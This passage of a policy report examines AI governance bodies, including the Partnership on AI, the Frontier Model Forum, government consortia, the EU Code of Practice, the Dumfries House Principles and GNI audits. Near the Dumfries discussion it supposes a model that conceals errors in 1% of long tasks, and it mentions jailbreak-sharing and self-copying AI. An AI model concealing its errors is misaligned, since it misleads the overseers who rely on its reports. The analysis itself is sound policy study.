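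The corporate share in earlier years is harder to trace because neither Partnership on AI's *Our Funding* nor the tax filings give percentages. It was probably high at first, when the Partnership relied on the founding companies' grants. By the time the older governance page was written, the funders also included Luminate, Pivotal Ventures, and the Knight and Sloan foundations.

The filings do show how far the Partnership relied on large donors of either kind. US tax rules require many charities to calculate how much of their support comes from a broad base. With some exceptions, they must exclude the part of each donor's giving over five years that exceeds 2% of total support. The Partnership's total support for 2020 to 2024 was $35.0 million, so the cut-off was about $700,000 per donor. The amounts above the cut-off added up to $15.0 million. The return does not include the number or names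 of the donors who exceeded it, but if there were six, for example, they gave about $19.2 million in total, or 55% of all support.

| Year | Revenue ($ million) | Spending ($ million) | Net assets at year end ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 7.5 | 0.8 | 6.6 |
| 2018 | 10.2 | 3.0 | 13.9 |
| 2019 | 6.1 | 7.2 | 12.8 |
| 2020 | 7.7 | 8.5 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 6.0 | 8.5 | 9.6 |
| 2022 | 6.6 | 8.0 | 8.1 |
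| 2023 | 6.5 | 8.0 | 6.6 |
| 2024 | 9.0 | 8.4 | 7.2 |

The Partnership spent more than it received in every year from 2019 to 2023, according to these figures, which ProPublica took from the filings. At the end of 2018 its net assets would have covered nearly two years at the following year's rate of spending. By the end of 2023 they covered about ten months. An organisation with smaller reserves has less time to replace a lost donor, so its director has to think harder before publishing something that could drive one away.

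Under the Partnership's rules, companies' main contributions go to its general budget rather than to particular projects, so a company cannot use them to buy a favourable study, though it can still decline to renew its funding. The Partnership also discloses some conflicts directly. In the *Funding Disclosure* attached to one study, it told readers that Apple was a donor and that an Apple employee had sat on its board when the study first appeared. Readers can discount the findings if they think that matters, without having to search tax filings for the connection.

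### Access Now's resignation

The digital-rights group Access Now resigned from the Partnership in October 2020 after about a year as a member. In a public letter to the Partnership's leaders, it wrote that it had found "an increasingly smaller role for civil society". It had joined hoping to affect how companies behaved, but did not find that the Partnership had "influenced or changed the attitude of member companies" or encouraged them to consult civil society systematically.

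Access Now also complained that the Partnership's publications had not been useful for the group's own priorities because members' views differed so radically. It wanted companies and governments to assess the effects of AI on human rights and to rule out some uses altogether. In particular, it wanted a ban on facial recognition and other biometric technology that enables mass surveillance. It recognised that the Partnership would not adopt that position, and preferred to focus on governments, which were becoming more willing to impose bans. Access Now wrote politely, calling membership "a good learning experience".

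Members disagreed over facial recognition. Amazon and Microsoft were among its best-known vendors, while three other members, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, had led or supported bans. Earlier in 2020 the Partnership had published educational material on the technology but had taken no position on whether anyone should use it.

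Terah Lyons, the Partnership's executive director, replied through VentureBeat that changing industry practice took time and that the organisation had been running programmes for only two years. She said some companies had already made "incremental choices" because of their involvement, and she expected more results over the following year. Her examples were Facebook and Microsoft's participation in the deepfake challenge and some work on fairness and transparency, though she declined to name the companies involved in that work. On facial recognition, she said the Partnership decided case by case where it could have the most effect and would not always be in the best position to take a stance.

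Access Now's criticism was well founded in the case of facial recognition. In June 2020, during mass protests over racial justice, Amazon and Microsoft had announced temporary halts to sales of the technology to US police. The Partnership had taken no position, so pressure from elsewhere probably had more influence on those decisions. The Partnership had criticised courtroom software that most of its corporate members did not sell, which makes its silence on a product that two of them sold look less like a neutral choice of priorities.

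Lyons's examples did not answer the main complaint, because entering or supporting a competition does not change how a company treats the public, and nobody could check the unnamed cases. Her request for more time was more reasonable, since Access Now had been a member for only a year. The Partnership on AI later reported that OpenAI had committed to the Partnership's guidelines on buying data work, which are meant to improve conditions for the people who label and check training data. This is the kind of change Lyons had predicted, although the evidence comes from the Partnership itself.

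Some other rights groups stayed. The ACLU shared Access Now's opposition to facial recognition but was still a partner in 2025, as were Article 19, the AI Now Institute and Data & Society. Esha Bhandari, an ACLU lawyer, joined the Partnership's board in 2024. The ACLU evidently thought it could work inside the Partnership and campaign for bans outside it. Staying is only modest evidence that a group is satisfied, because nonprofits pay nothing for membership and can remain on the list without doing much. Amnesty International, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Human Rights Watch were members when Access Now resigned, but none appears on the Partnership's 2023 list, which does not give dates or reasons for their departures.

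### Why consensus produces weak positions

A simple model shows why a body with members this far apart would struggle to recommend a ban. Positions on facial recognition run from 0 (no restriction) to 10 (a complete ban). The body's current position is 0, and its five members prefer 1, 2, 5, 8 and 10. Each member accepts any proposal that is at least as close to its preference as 0 is.

The member at 1 accepts nothing stricter than 2, so if everyone must agree, the body can go no further than 2. If four votes out of five are enough, the member at 2 sets the limit, which rises to 4. Under simple majority rule, a proposal of 5 would defeat any alternative. The members' views are the same in all three cases, so the difference comes only from the voting rule.

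Drafters can also settle for wording that suits both sides, as the Partnership's group seems to have done in the pretrial report. That keeps the members together, but a legislator deciding whether to ban something learns little from it.

Consensus helps legislators, who can be fairly confident that a restriction accepted by Amazon, Microsoft and the ACLU will not meet much organised opposition. Majority rule could also drive away the companies whose behaviour the body wants to change. The body could keep its consensus rule but publish dissents to be more informative. A paper on facial recognition could have set out the agreed facts and then named the members who wanted a ban, with their reasons. Access Now would have had less reason to call the result useless, although Amazon might not have wanted to be listed as opposing a ban.

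### Leaving as a source of leverage

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people can respond to an organisation's decline by leaving, which he called exit, or by staying and complaining, which he called voice. Complaints carry more weight when those in charge believe the complainer might leave. But if leaving is easy, the most demanding people tend to go first, and the organisation loses its best critics. Hirschman had noticed this in Nigeria, where the state railway's service stayed poor despite competition from trucks. The customers who would have complained most had switched to trucks, and the government covered the railway's losses.

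Civil-society groups inside an AI body have few ways to put pressure on companies other than threatening to leave. They cannot offer money or access to models, and much of what the companies gain from them is credibility. A threat to leave therefore works when losing that credibility would hurt the companies more than the concession would. Facial recognition was a poor case for such a threat, because Amazon and Microsoft would have had to support a ban on something they sold in order to keep one member out of more than 100. Access Now might have done better if it had demanded something smaller, such as a written reply from each company to civil society's comments, or if several groups had been ready to leave with it.

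A group can leave only once, and the members who remain then have one ally fewer. Outsiders learn much more if the group publishes its reasons than if its name is quietly removed from a website. Access Now's public explanation prompted a reporter to ask Lyons what the companies had changed. The Electronic Frontier Foundation also gave its reasons publicly when it left the Global Network Initiative, a body concerned with privacy and free expression online, in 2013.

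Groups could get more from the threat of leaving by setting their terms when they join. A consumer association might join for 18 months, publish three changes it wants from member companies, and then report whether it got them before deciding whether to renew. The companies would know what would make the association leave, and outsiders would have a reason to take its membership seriously if it stayed.

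### A critical review of 40 initiatives

Access Now's experience resembles that of civil-society groups in older industries. In 2020 MSI Integrity, a nonprofit that began at Harvard Law School's human-rights clinic, published *Not Fit-for-Purpose*. The report drew on about a decade of research into 40 international initiatives that set standards for companies. The initiatives included the Forest Stewardship Council, Fairtrade International and the Global Network Initiative.

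MSI Integrity asked whether the initiatives involved affected people in decisions, whether their standards addressed the causes of abuse, and whether their monitoring could detect violations. It also asked whether victims could obtain a remedy and whether there was evidence that the initiatives had made people better protected. Only about one in eight initiatives had representatives of affected populations on its governing body. MSI Integrity concluded that the initiatives could be useful for learning, dialogue and building trust, but had not proved effective at holding companies accountable or protecting people's rights. It argued that governments should not treat them as a substitute for regulation.

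Defenders of these initiatives reply that most were never meant to replace the law, and that many arose because governments were unable or unwilling to enforce it. They say the initiatives should be compared with what would have happened without them. Dorothée Baumann-Pauly and three colleagues had made a more favourable case in 2017, arguing that single-industry initiatives could earn legitimacy if they set standards and checked whether companies met them. Their examples were the Fair Labor Association and the Global Network Initiative. Two of the four had helped to found or lead those bodies, so they knew the subject unusually well but also had a stake in the answer.

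The defenders have a point that a lack of proof that an initiative protects people does not show that it fails to. The report could not compare the same factories or plantations with and without an initiative. But this uncertainty is a poor reason to rely on an initiative that cannot detect violations. An initiative that wants governments to trust it should be able to offer some evidence of its effects after a decade or more.

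Unlike most of the 40, the Partnership on AI issues guidance and does not certify companies. MSI Integrity's questions about monitoring and remedies would reveal large gaps in its work, but partly because it never took on those tasks. MSI Integrity's conclusion about dialogue fits the Partnership better. The people Leibowicz interviewed valued it for honest conversation, while Access Now left because it wanted changes in corporate behaviour, and both could be right about it.

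### The unequal cost of taking part

Even when membership is free, taking part requires staff time. Suppose that reading drafts, attending calls and writing comments takes two days a week. That is 8% of the working time of a rights group with five employees, but 0.8% of that of a company policy team of 50. The company can send a specialist to every working group, while the rights group has to choose one and miss the discussions in the others. Even if both have equal rights as members, the company is likely to have much more influence on the final text. Short deadlines add to the smaller group's disadvantage, as civil-society groups found during the drafting of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

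Distance adds to the cost of taking part. The Partnership on AI had partners in 17 countries in 2023. Its online meetings that year drew people from 13 countries, and its in-person meetings from nine. The 74 people on its steering committees, who guide the work most closely, came from six. The range of countries narrowed at each step towards the people with the most influence, though these figures do not show which countries were missing or why.

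The Partnership on AI held its annual forum in Geneva in July 2026, alongside a United Nations meeting on AI governance. It wrote afterwards, in *Responsible AI Takes Shape* (2026), that such gatherings, including its own, often try to be inclusive but remain "prohibitive in practice for civil society and Global South participants". It blamed their concentration in expensive cities that are hard to reach. Geneva is one of those cities, and the Partnership's previous forums were in San Francisco and Seattle. The Partnership promised to think carefully about where and how it brings people together, but gave no budget or target.

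Online meetings and longer deadlines would help at little cost. Paying small groups for their time would help more, since travel funding does not cover the hours their staff spend on drafts. But a group that depends on a company's money to attend is in a weak position to criticise that company or threaten to leave. Foundations could pay into a common fund instead, and the body could publish who receives the money. The Partnership on AI (2026) announced a $500,000 philanthropic grant in May for work on transparency and accountability, and that money might be suitable.

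## How the bodies win the trust of governments

Governments can afford to send staff to the meetings that small rights groups miss, but they are short of knowledge about the newest AI models because companies build and test these in private. A safety body can earn officials' trust by supplying some of that knowledge, though most of it comes from the companies that the officials may have to regulate.

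### What officials and companies exchange

An official who has to write a rule about dangerous AI capabilities needs to know what the newest models can do, how reliably tests can detect this and how much a safeguard would cost. The companies know most of this, and they pay the people who understand it far more than a ministry can. In return for sharing it, they want rules that their engineers can follow and advance notice of them. In a 2002 study of lobbying in the European Union, the political scientist Pieter Bouwen described a similar trade, arguing that EU institutions give access to those who bring information they need and that large companies are especially good at supplying technical expertise.

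A joint body can make it easier for companies to give governments information in return for workable rules. Suppose a ministry wants AI companies to test every new model for its ability to help someone make biological weapons. No company wants to tell the ministry, or its rivals, where its test performs badly. A joint body could collect the methods of five companies, remove the names, and report that the tests take between two and six weeks and that the quicker ones miss some failures. The ministry learns something that no single company would have told it, and the companies avoid a rule that gives them only three days to run the tests.

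The same need for expertise leads governments to invite companies to meetings between states. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) is a memo on the intergovernmental AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in 2023. It recommends including the leading laboratories in the core discussions on advanced AI, as observers if only countries can be members, because the laboratories develop the technology. Two of the memo's 30 authors worked at Google DeepMind. Readers can still judge the recommendation on its merits, but expertise on this subject is evidently hard to assemble without involving the companies.

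### How the same exchange leads to capture

Officials can end up serving the companies' interests without anyone lying or offering a bribe. In the example, the ministry learned how long the laboratories' current tests take. If it then requires a six-week test, the companies will have to do little more than they already do. A better test might take four months, but nobody mentions it because no laboratory runs one.

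The companies can also choose which true facts to share. Suppose each of the five laboratories has run four tests on its model, and each test had a 30% chance of failing, independently of the others. About six of the 20 tests will have failed. But the chance that a given laboratory failed all four is 0.3⁴, or less than 1%, so nearly every laboratory has at least one pass to report. If each one sends the ministry its best result, there is a 96% chance that the ministry sees five passes and no failures. The ministry could prevent this by agreeing with the laboratories, before they run the tests, which results they will send.

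For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and three colleagues asked 17 AI policy experts how companies influence policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems officials work on, and nine mentioned information management. These are impressions, so they show what the experts worry about more than how often regulatory capture happens. They do suggest that a ministry should check who chose the topic as well as whether a body's information is accurate.

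The best protection against selective reporting is for the government to employ people who can run tests themselves. They don't have to repeat every test, since a few surprise checks would make it riskier to leave out results. A government without such staff can at least ask academics, unions and smaller competitors to comment on what the body tells it.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum's membership rules define a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. A company can therefore belong even if its model is somewhat behind the leader's.

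The Forum's members fund it through fees, and their representatives make up the operating board that oversees its executive director, Chris Meserole. Under US tax law it is a nonprofit in the category for trade associations and chambers of commerce, not the one for charities. It says it does not lobby. In 2023 the founders promised an advisory board of outsiders within months, but in 2024 the Forum's website still described that board's contribution in the future tense. The delay may have had an innocent explanation, but the promise was easy to keep because an advisory board costs little to appoint.

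The Forum's reports are its most visible service to governments. In 2025 it published a series on how companies can assess dangerous capabilities, decide when a risk is too high, apply safeguards and use outside assessors. Shared definitions save a lot of work for an official comparing six companies' safety policies that each use different terms. The Forum also bases its definition of good practice on what its members do or are willing to do. If a law then requires companies to follow "industry best practice", members will be held largely to standards they wrote themselves.

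The Forum also supports outside research. In October 2023, its members and several philanthropists announced the AI Safety Fund, with more than $10 million for independent researchers. The fund is small by the industry's standards, since OpenAI's Sam Altman has said that GPT-4 alone cost more than $100 million to train, but $10 million can support a good deal of academic work. An outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund until the Forum took over in 2025. The change weakened the fund's independence, because researchers who want another grant now apply to a body whose board consists of the companies they study.

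The information-sharing arrangement may be more valuable to governments than the reports or the fund. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, such as a jailbreak that works on several companies' models; threats, such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model; and capabilities that could endanger the public. If one company discovers that a sequence of questions gets past its safeguards on biological weapons, the others can test their own models the same day.

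The agreement covers the member companies, but the Forum's stated aims also include sharing information with governments, academics and civil society. The Forum has not published the confidentiality terms, so an official cannot tell whether a company may stop it from passing the company's report to a government, or whether the other members learn who submitted it. Keeping the content of reports secret is sensible, since a published jailbreak would help attackers, but the rules for handling them could be public. Cybersecurity organisations already use a published system of colour labels, the Traffic Light Protocol, to tell recipients how widely they may share a warning.

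| Part of the Forum's work | What outsiders can check | What they cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Membership and board | Which companies belong | How their representatives vote |
| Money | Total income and spending, from its tax returns | How much influence each company's fees buy |
| Technical reports | The text, and whether members' own policies match it | What members removed from the drafts |
| AI Safety Fund | Who received grants and what they published | Whether applicants avoided subjects that members would dislike |
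| Information sharing | That the members signed an agreement, and its general scope | What they shared, how fast, and whether anyone acted on it |

The Forum could reduce the uncertainty in the last row without revealing anything dangerous. It could publish how many warnings its members sent each year, the median time before the other members received them, and how many warnings led a company to change a safeguard. A government official with security clearance could confirm the figures. Governments now have good reason to use the Forum's technical work but little evidence that they can rely on its private warning system.

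### Consortia that governments convene

A government that does not want companies to control the exchange can convene the group itself. The United States did this in 2024 with a consortium around its new AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had created inside NIST. The Commerce Department announced the first 200 or so members that February. Five groups of members worked on the risks of generative AI, synthetic content, capability tests, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), and safety and security.

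The consortium gave NIST advice from far more people than it could have hired. But the most sensitive exchange took place outside the consortium, under separate agreements that the institute signed with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. These gave the institute access to major new models before and after their release. The separation is understandable, since no company would hand an unreleased model to a group of 200 organisations that includes its competitors. It also left the consortium's nonprofits out of the part of the work that mattered most to the companies.

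President Trump revoked the executive order behind the institute in January 2025. In March *Wired* reported that NIST had sent consortium members a new agreement that omitted "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" and added a request for work on reducing ideological bias. In June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He said people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", and made the centre the industry's main point of contact in government for testing.

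The consortium survived, and in 2026 it too dropped "safety" from its name. It still gave companies access to government and provided NIST with advisers. But a civil-society group that had joined to work on fairness found that the purpose of its membership had changed without its consent. Members cannot easily take over a body convened by a government, but a newly elected government can change its purpose.

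The United Kingdom has used a consortium for the narrower job of AI assurance, which means checking whether an AI system works as its supplier claims and telling customers the result. The government launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium on 9 June 2026 with BCS, the professional body for people who work in IT. The consortium aims to build trust in AI and help the economy grow through responsible adoption, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026). The government had promised such a consortium in September 2025, in a plan that began with a voluntary code of ethics for the people who do these checks. The plan also covered the skills they need and the information companies should give them.

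The American consortium brings together AI companies and others to work on measurement, while the British plan focuses on the people who assess AI systems. That could make the British consortium more useful to a hospital or bank that has to choose an assessor, but less useful for finding out what a frontier model can do. The British consortium also has its own conflict of interest, because assessment firms benefit if the government tells everyone to buy assessments. A code of ethics will mean more if an assessor who breaks it can lose the right to practise.

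### Drafting the EU's Code of Practice

A much larger group drafted the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which has legal consequences. The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that supply general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots, but describes many of those duties in broad terms. The code explains how a company can meet them. Companies may choose whether to sign the code, but they must obey the Act either way.

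Nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening meeting on 30 September 2024, including companies, academics, rights groups and organisations representing authors and artists. They were divided into four working groups:

- transparency and copyright
- identifying and assessing the most serious risks, which the Act calls systemic
- technical measures to reduce those risks
- companies' internal management of them

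Independent experts, 13 by the end, chaired the groups and drafted the text, and the European Commission's AI Office organised the process. The participants did not write the text or vote on it. The experts published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and the Commission received the final code on 10 July 2025, more than two months late.

The Commission also invited the companies that build the models to separate workshops with the chairs. In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which both monitor lobbying, complained that this gave the companies privileged access. Other participants mostly had to type questions into Slido, an app for large meetings, and vote for the ones they wanted answered. Rights groups also objected to short deadlines, such as the two weeks they had to comment on the first draft.

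The Commission had explained at the start that the drafters needed to discuss the details with the companies in workshops because the companies would have to apply the code. It said the AI Office would give all participants the minutes. The Act itself gives model providers and civil society different roles. It allows the AI Office to invite providers to take part in drawing up codes, and says that civil society and others "may support the process".

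The Commission also had to limit discussion, because a single round of three-minute comments from 1,000 participants would take 50 hours. It was reasonable to ask a company whether its engineers could carry out a proposed test. But if a company tells the chairs that a requirement would take a year to meet, a rights group that reads this in the minutes two weeks later has lost the chance to ask for evidence. The AI Office could have invited a few civil-society technical experts to each workshop under the same confidentiality rules.

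The third draft of the code worried rights groups because it moved large-scale illegal discrimination from the list of risks that every signatory had to assess to a list of risks to consider. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested. The final code names four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they have more freedom to decide which of these matter.

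This sequence is consistent with company influence but does not prove it. The drafters may have concluded for themselves that the Act's definition of systemic risk required a shorter list, and the US government was also pressing the EU to relax its technology rules. The companies did not get everything they wanted. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act.

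The list of signatories that the Commission published on 1 August 2025 had 26 names, including the French company Mistral AI and five of the Frontier Model Forum's six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not those on transparency and copyright. Groups representing authors, musicians and other rights holders had rejected the result in a joint statement on 30 July, three days before the Act's copyright duties took effect.

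Signing the code gives a company a simpler way to show that it complies with the Act. A company that does not sign has to show this by other means and can expect more questions. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that break the Act's rules on general-purpose models. This makes the code far more useful to governments than a document that companies can sign and then ignore. Velasco and colleagues note that the code also built on voluntary promises companies had made at the AI summits, such as the promise in Seoul in 2024 to publish plans for managing serious risks. The drafters could therefore work from commitments that companies had already accepted in public.

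### A private body between companies and the state

Some writers think governments should let private organisations do more of the supervising. In the most detailed proposal, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025), the government would authorise several private bodies to certify AI developers. A developer could volunteer for oversight by the body of its choice. If that body confirmed that the developer met a heightened standard of care, the law would protect the developer from certain civil claims when users misused its models.

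Suppose a criminal uses a chatbot to write software that shuts down a hospital's computers. Under Ball's scheme, the hospital could not win damages from a certified developer for the criminal's misuse, although it might from an uncertified one. This protection gives developers a reason to volunteer for certification. The certifier would examine the whole company, not just individual models, because developers now update their models almost weekly. Ball doubts that a single government regulator could adapt fast enough. He wants several private bodies to compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking, with the government overseeing them.

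Such a body might also learn things that companies would keep from a regulator. Ball gives a legal reason for using an intermediary, which is that AI developers could save effort by sharing safety research but may break antitrust law if they exchange it directly with competitors. The same difficulty affects the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Companies also have reason to fear telling a regulator about a dangerous fault, because the regulator may use the report as evidence for a fine, and a freedom-of-information request might make it public. A neutral body that can't impose fines could promise to use the report only to fix the problem and warn others.

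Aviation offers a successful precedent. In 1975 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asked pilots to report their mistakes, but many were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which could not punish them, took over collecting the reports in 1976. It removes names before sharing what it learns, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report within ten days. The system has since received more than a million reports.

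The most serious objection is that the secrecy that encourages companies to report problems also keeps those problems from the officials who could act on them. Suppose a company gains benefits worth 2 from reporting a problem, such as advice and continued certification, but would face a penalty of 10 if the regulator found out. It will report only if the chance that the body passes the report on is below 2/10, or 20%. If the penalty is 100, the chance must be below 2%. The body would therefore hear about minor faults fairly easily, but to hear about the worst ones it would almost have to guarantee that the government would not find out.

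Waiving penalties for prompt reports would help, as it does in aviation. But the FAA's arrangement does not cover crimes or accidents, which pilots and airlines have to report elsewhere. NASA also receives no fees from the airlines. An AI certifier that competes for customers would have a reason to overlook problems, because being strict might lose it business to a more lenient rival. Ball recognises the danger of a "race to the bottom" and includes safeguards such as government oversight. But the scheme was attractive because officials lack technical knowledge, and they would need much of that knowledge to notice that a certifier had become too lenient.

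Regulators also have more power to learn about incidents than the argument assumes. California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office and exempts those reports from public-records requests. The AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving the most capable models. Such laws can't ensure that a company notices a problem or describes it in full, so a private body could still collect useful reports of near misses, but it would be unwise to make it the only body that receives reports of serious incidents.

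### The Dumfries House Principles

A respected convener can bring companies and officials together without any new law or organisation. In September 2026 King Charles III invited AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland to consider whether they could agree on a set of principles. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that organises discussions on international affairs, then ran further talks with them. The talks included people from industry, government and universities, according to Adevărul's *Regele Charles a reunit șefii OpenAI, Google și Nvidia*. On 4 December the Foundation published the ten Dumfries House Principles, and the King held a reception at Buckingham Palace for the companies and the prime minister, Andy Burnham.

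News reports differed on what the companies had done. LBC's headline, *Tech giants agree guiding principles for AI after roundtable with King*, suggested a joint commitment. Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026) reported that no company had formally signed, and that royal sources saw the companies' attendance and help with drafting as signs of voluntary support. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) supports the more cautious account. It announces principles that "evolved through further confidential discussions". The longer version in IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) mentions no signatures either, and says the aim is not to prescribe a regulatory system. The companies helped to write the principles and several praised them, but none signed them. Six technology companies had gone a little further in September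 by signing a voluntary accord at the White House.

The King's main contribution was to bring competitors together. In WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*, Andrew Rogoyski of the Surrey Institute for People-Centered AI attributed this to the appeal of a palace invitation and Britain's position outside the US-China rivalry. Unlike most bodies that try to bring these companies together, the King also sells no AI and does not need their money. An executive can accept his invitation without appearing to give in to a regulator or a rival.

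The same neutrality also limits his influence. By convention the monarch stays out of party politics, so he cannot campaign for a law or publicly accuse a company of breaking the principles. He also may not have kept every leader's attention. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, attended in September but not in December, and The National reported that Anthropic sent its head of global affairs to the first meeting and a regional policy leader to the second. This is weak evidence of declining interest, since the second event was partly a ceremony.

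The principles range from very general to fairly specific. Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) reports that they include the statements that AI is an essential engine of progress and that prudence at the frontier is common sense. Both sides of almost any dispute could accept these. Suppose that, a week before a competitor's launch, a laboratory finds that its new model conceals errors in 1% of long tasks. The principles call for AI to be "safe, honest and transparent by design", but they don't set an acceptable rate of concealed errors or require the laboratory to tell anyone about them. The laboratory could release the model with a warning and describe that decision as prudent.

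Other passages are more useful to governments. One reserves decisions to kill or convict people, or to deny them care or liberty, for humans, and adds that human approval must be real rather than ceremonial. The document also calls for international agreement on red lines for biological weapons, AI that copies itself without permission, and attacks on critical systems. Another passage says developers and deployers should share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". Legislators could turn that sentence into a rule about who pays for such harms, though a court could not apply it as it stands.

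Burnham may soon be able to use this wording. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in January 2027, and he wants leaders to ratify a global agreement on AI at the Manchester summit that November. His officials could ask each company whether it would support the passages on red lines and shared responsibility as binding rules. A company that refused would have to explain why it had welcomed those passages at the palace.

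## Outside checks on whether companies keep their promises

If a company had signed the Dumfries House Principles, officials would still have needed a way to find out whether it was following them. Most of the evidence is on the company's own computers, and outsiders want to check the company's account of it.

### What a credible check needs

An outside check is an assessment, audit or test of a company by someone the company does not control. For the check to work, the promise must be specific enough that an assessor can tell whether the company broke it. The assessor must be competent, independent and able to see the evidence. The findings must be published, and the company must face a consequence if it broke the promise.

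No assessor could show that a laboratory had broken a promise to "take biological risks seriously", because the promise is too vague. An assessor can check a more specific promise, such as that biologists will test each new model for three weeks before release, by comparing the test dates with the release date. The assessor needs the laboratory's records rather than a summary of them, enough knowledge of biology to notice if the testers asked easy questions, and an income that does not depend on pleasing the laboratory. A public body such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, meets the last condition more easily than a contractor.

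A weakness at one point can undo the rest. In the earlier example, a company gained 10 by lying and lost 50 if someone exposed it, so lying stopped paying once the chance of exposure passed 20%. That chance depends on several steps. Suppose an assessor has an 80% chance of seeing the evidence of a broken promise, a 70% chance of recognising it and a 50% chance of getting the finding into print. The chance of exposure is then

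0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 28%,

which is enough to keep the company honest. If the company wins the right to edit the report, and the chance of publication drops to 30%, the chance of exposure falls to about 17% and lying pays again. The assessor is as skilled and well informed as before. A smaller penalty has a similar effect, since halving the loss to 25 raises the threshold to 40%.

### The Global Network Initiative

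The Global Network Initiative (GNI) has arranged checks on technology companies for more than a decade. It began in 2008, when relations between internet companies and rights groups were poor. Yahoo had given the Chinese authorities data about a journalist, Shi Tao, who was then arrested and convicted, and Google was censoring its Chinese search engine. Companies that join GNI promise to protect free expression and privacy when governments demand users' data or the removal of content. Rights groups, investors and academics are members too.

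An outside assessor examines each company every two or three years. Under the current rules (GNI, 2024), published as a toolkit, a committee accredits assessors for competence and independence. Each company then chooses an accredited assessor, negotiates the fee and pays it, so an assessor who hopes for repeat business has a reason to be lenient. Other members can object that a chosen assessor is not independent, and GNI's board then votes on the objection.

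The assessor reviews internal documents, interviews staff and usually studies eight cases, such as a government's demand for a user's messages. GNI's non-company members suggest cases, but the company and the assessor make the final choice. If they turn down a suggestion, the assessor must list it in the report and explain why. The company may write the first draft of the case studies and most other answers, which the assessor then verifies. The company also sees the draft report twice and can remove confidential material before GNI receives it, but the assessor must tell GNI whether the company withheld anything that materially affected the work.

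GNI's board, which includes non-company members, decides whether a member company is making a "good faith effort" to apply the principles and is improving over time. GNI publishes the decision and some general lessons in its annual report, but the company can keep out any non-public information. A company with compliance problems must write a plan to correct them. If it fails to carry out the plan, the board can place it under special review for 120 days and extend the review if necessary.

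The early assessments show how much assessors depend on the access companies give them. GNI acknowledged in its *Public report on the independent assessment process for Google, Microsoft and Yahoo* (2014) that the companies had limited what assessors could see, partly by claiming attorney-client privilege. All three companies still passed, which Access Now noted with approval in *Access welcomes the first round of GNI assessments*. In the round covering 2021 and 2022, assessors conducted 114 interviews and studied 88 cases at 11 companies, according to GNI (2023), and the board again found that every company had acted in good faith.

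A perfect pass rate is hard to interpret. If each of the 11 companies had a 10% chance of failing, all of them would pass about 31% of the time, compared with only 2% if each had a 30% chance. Failure is therefore probably uncommon, but this could be because the companies behave well or because "good faith" is an easy standard to meet. A company could hand over data that a rights group thinks it should have refused to disclose, and still show that it followed a reasonable procedure and improved on the previous year.

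The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a founding member, left in October 2013 after Edward Snowden's disclosures about the US National Security Agency showed that companies could receive secret government orders they were forbidden to discuss. In its resignation letter, EFF (2013) wrote that it did not believe audits, "no matter how independent", would uncover the weaknesses that such orders created. It therefore could no longer sign joint statements that relied on what companies said about their own security.

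In its letter, EFF also credited GNI with helping to make companies more aware of censorship and surveillance, and offered to keep working with it from outside. But EFF's objection was sound. An assessor can report that a company refused to show a document, but a secret order may prevent the company from admitting that the document exists. An assessor could face the same problem at an AI laboratory that does classified work for a government.

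A second member left over problems that GNI had more power to fix. In *NYU Center for Business and Human Rights resigns its membership*, Labowitz and Posner (2016) argued that GNI lacked the staff, money and shared vision to do its job, and asked for a "credible and transparent system" to evaluate companies. GNI has since published its procedures in great detail, but readers cannot see the reports themselves and still have to trust the board's reading of them.

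### Scoring companies from what they publish

Researchers without access to a company can still compare its promises with its public documents. In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Nobody set up a way to check whether the companies kept their commitments.

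Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models to find faults, or ran a programme to detect threats from its own staff. Two researchers separately answered each question for each company, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. The whole team then settled the disagreements.

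The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, Anthropic was second with 80%, and Apple was last with 13%. The weakest area was the security of model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a model, where eleven companies scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average for this area as 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results, but the company scores they describe fit the lower figure. The next weakest area was rewarding outsiders who report faults, at 34%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, and no company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

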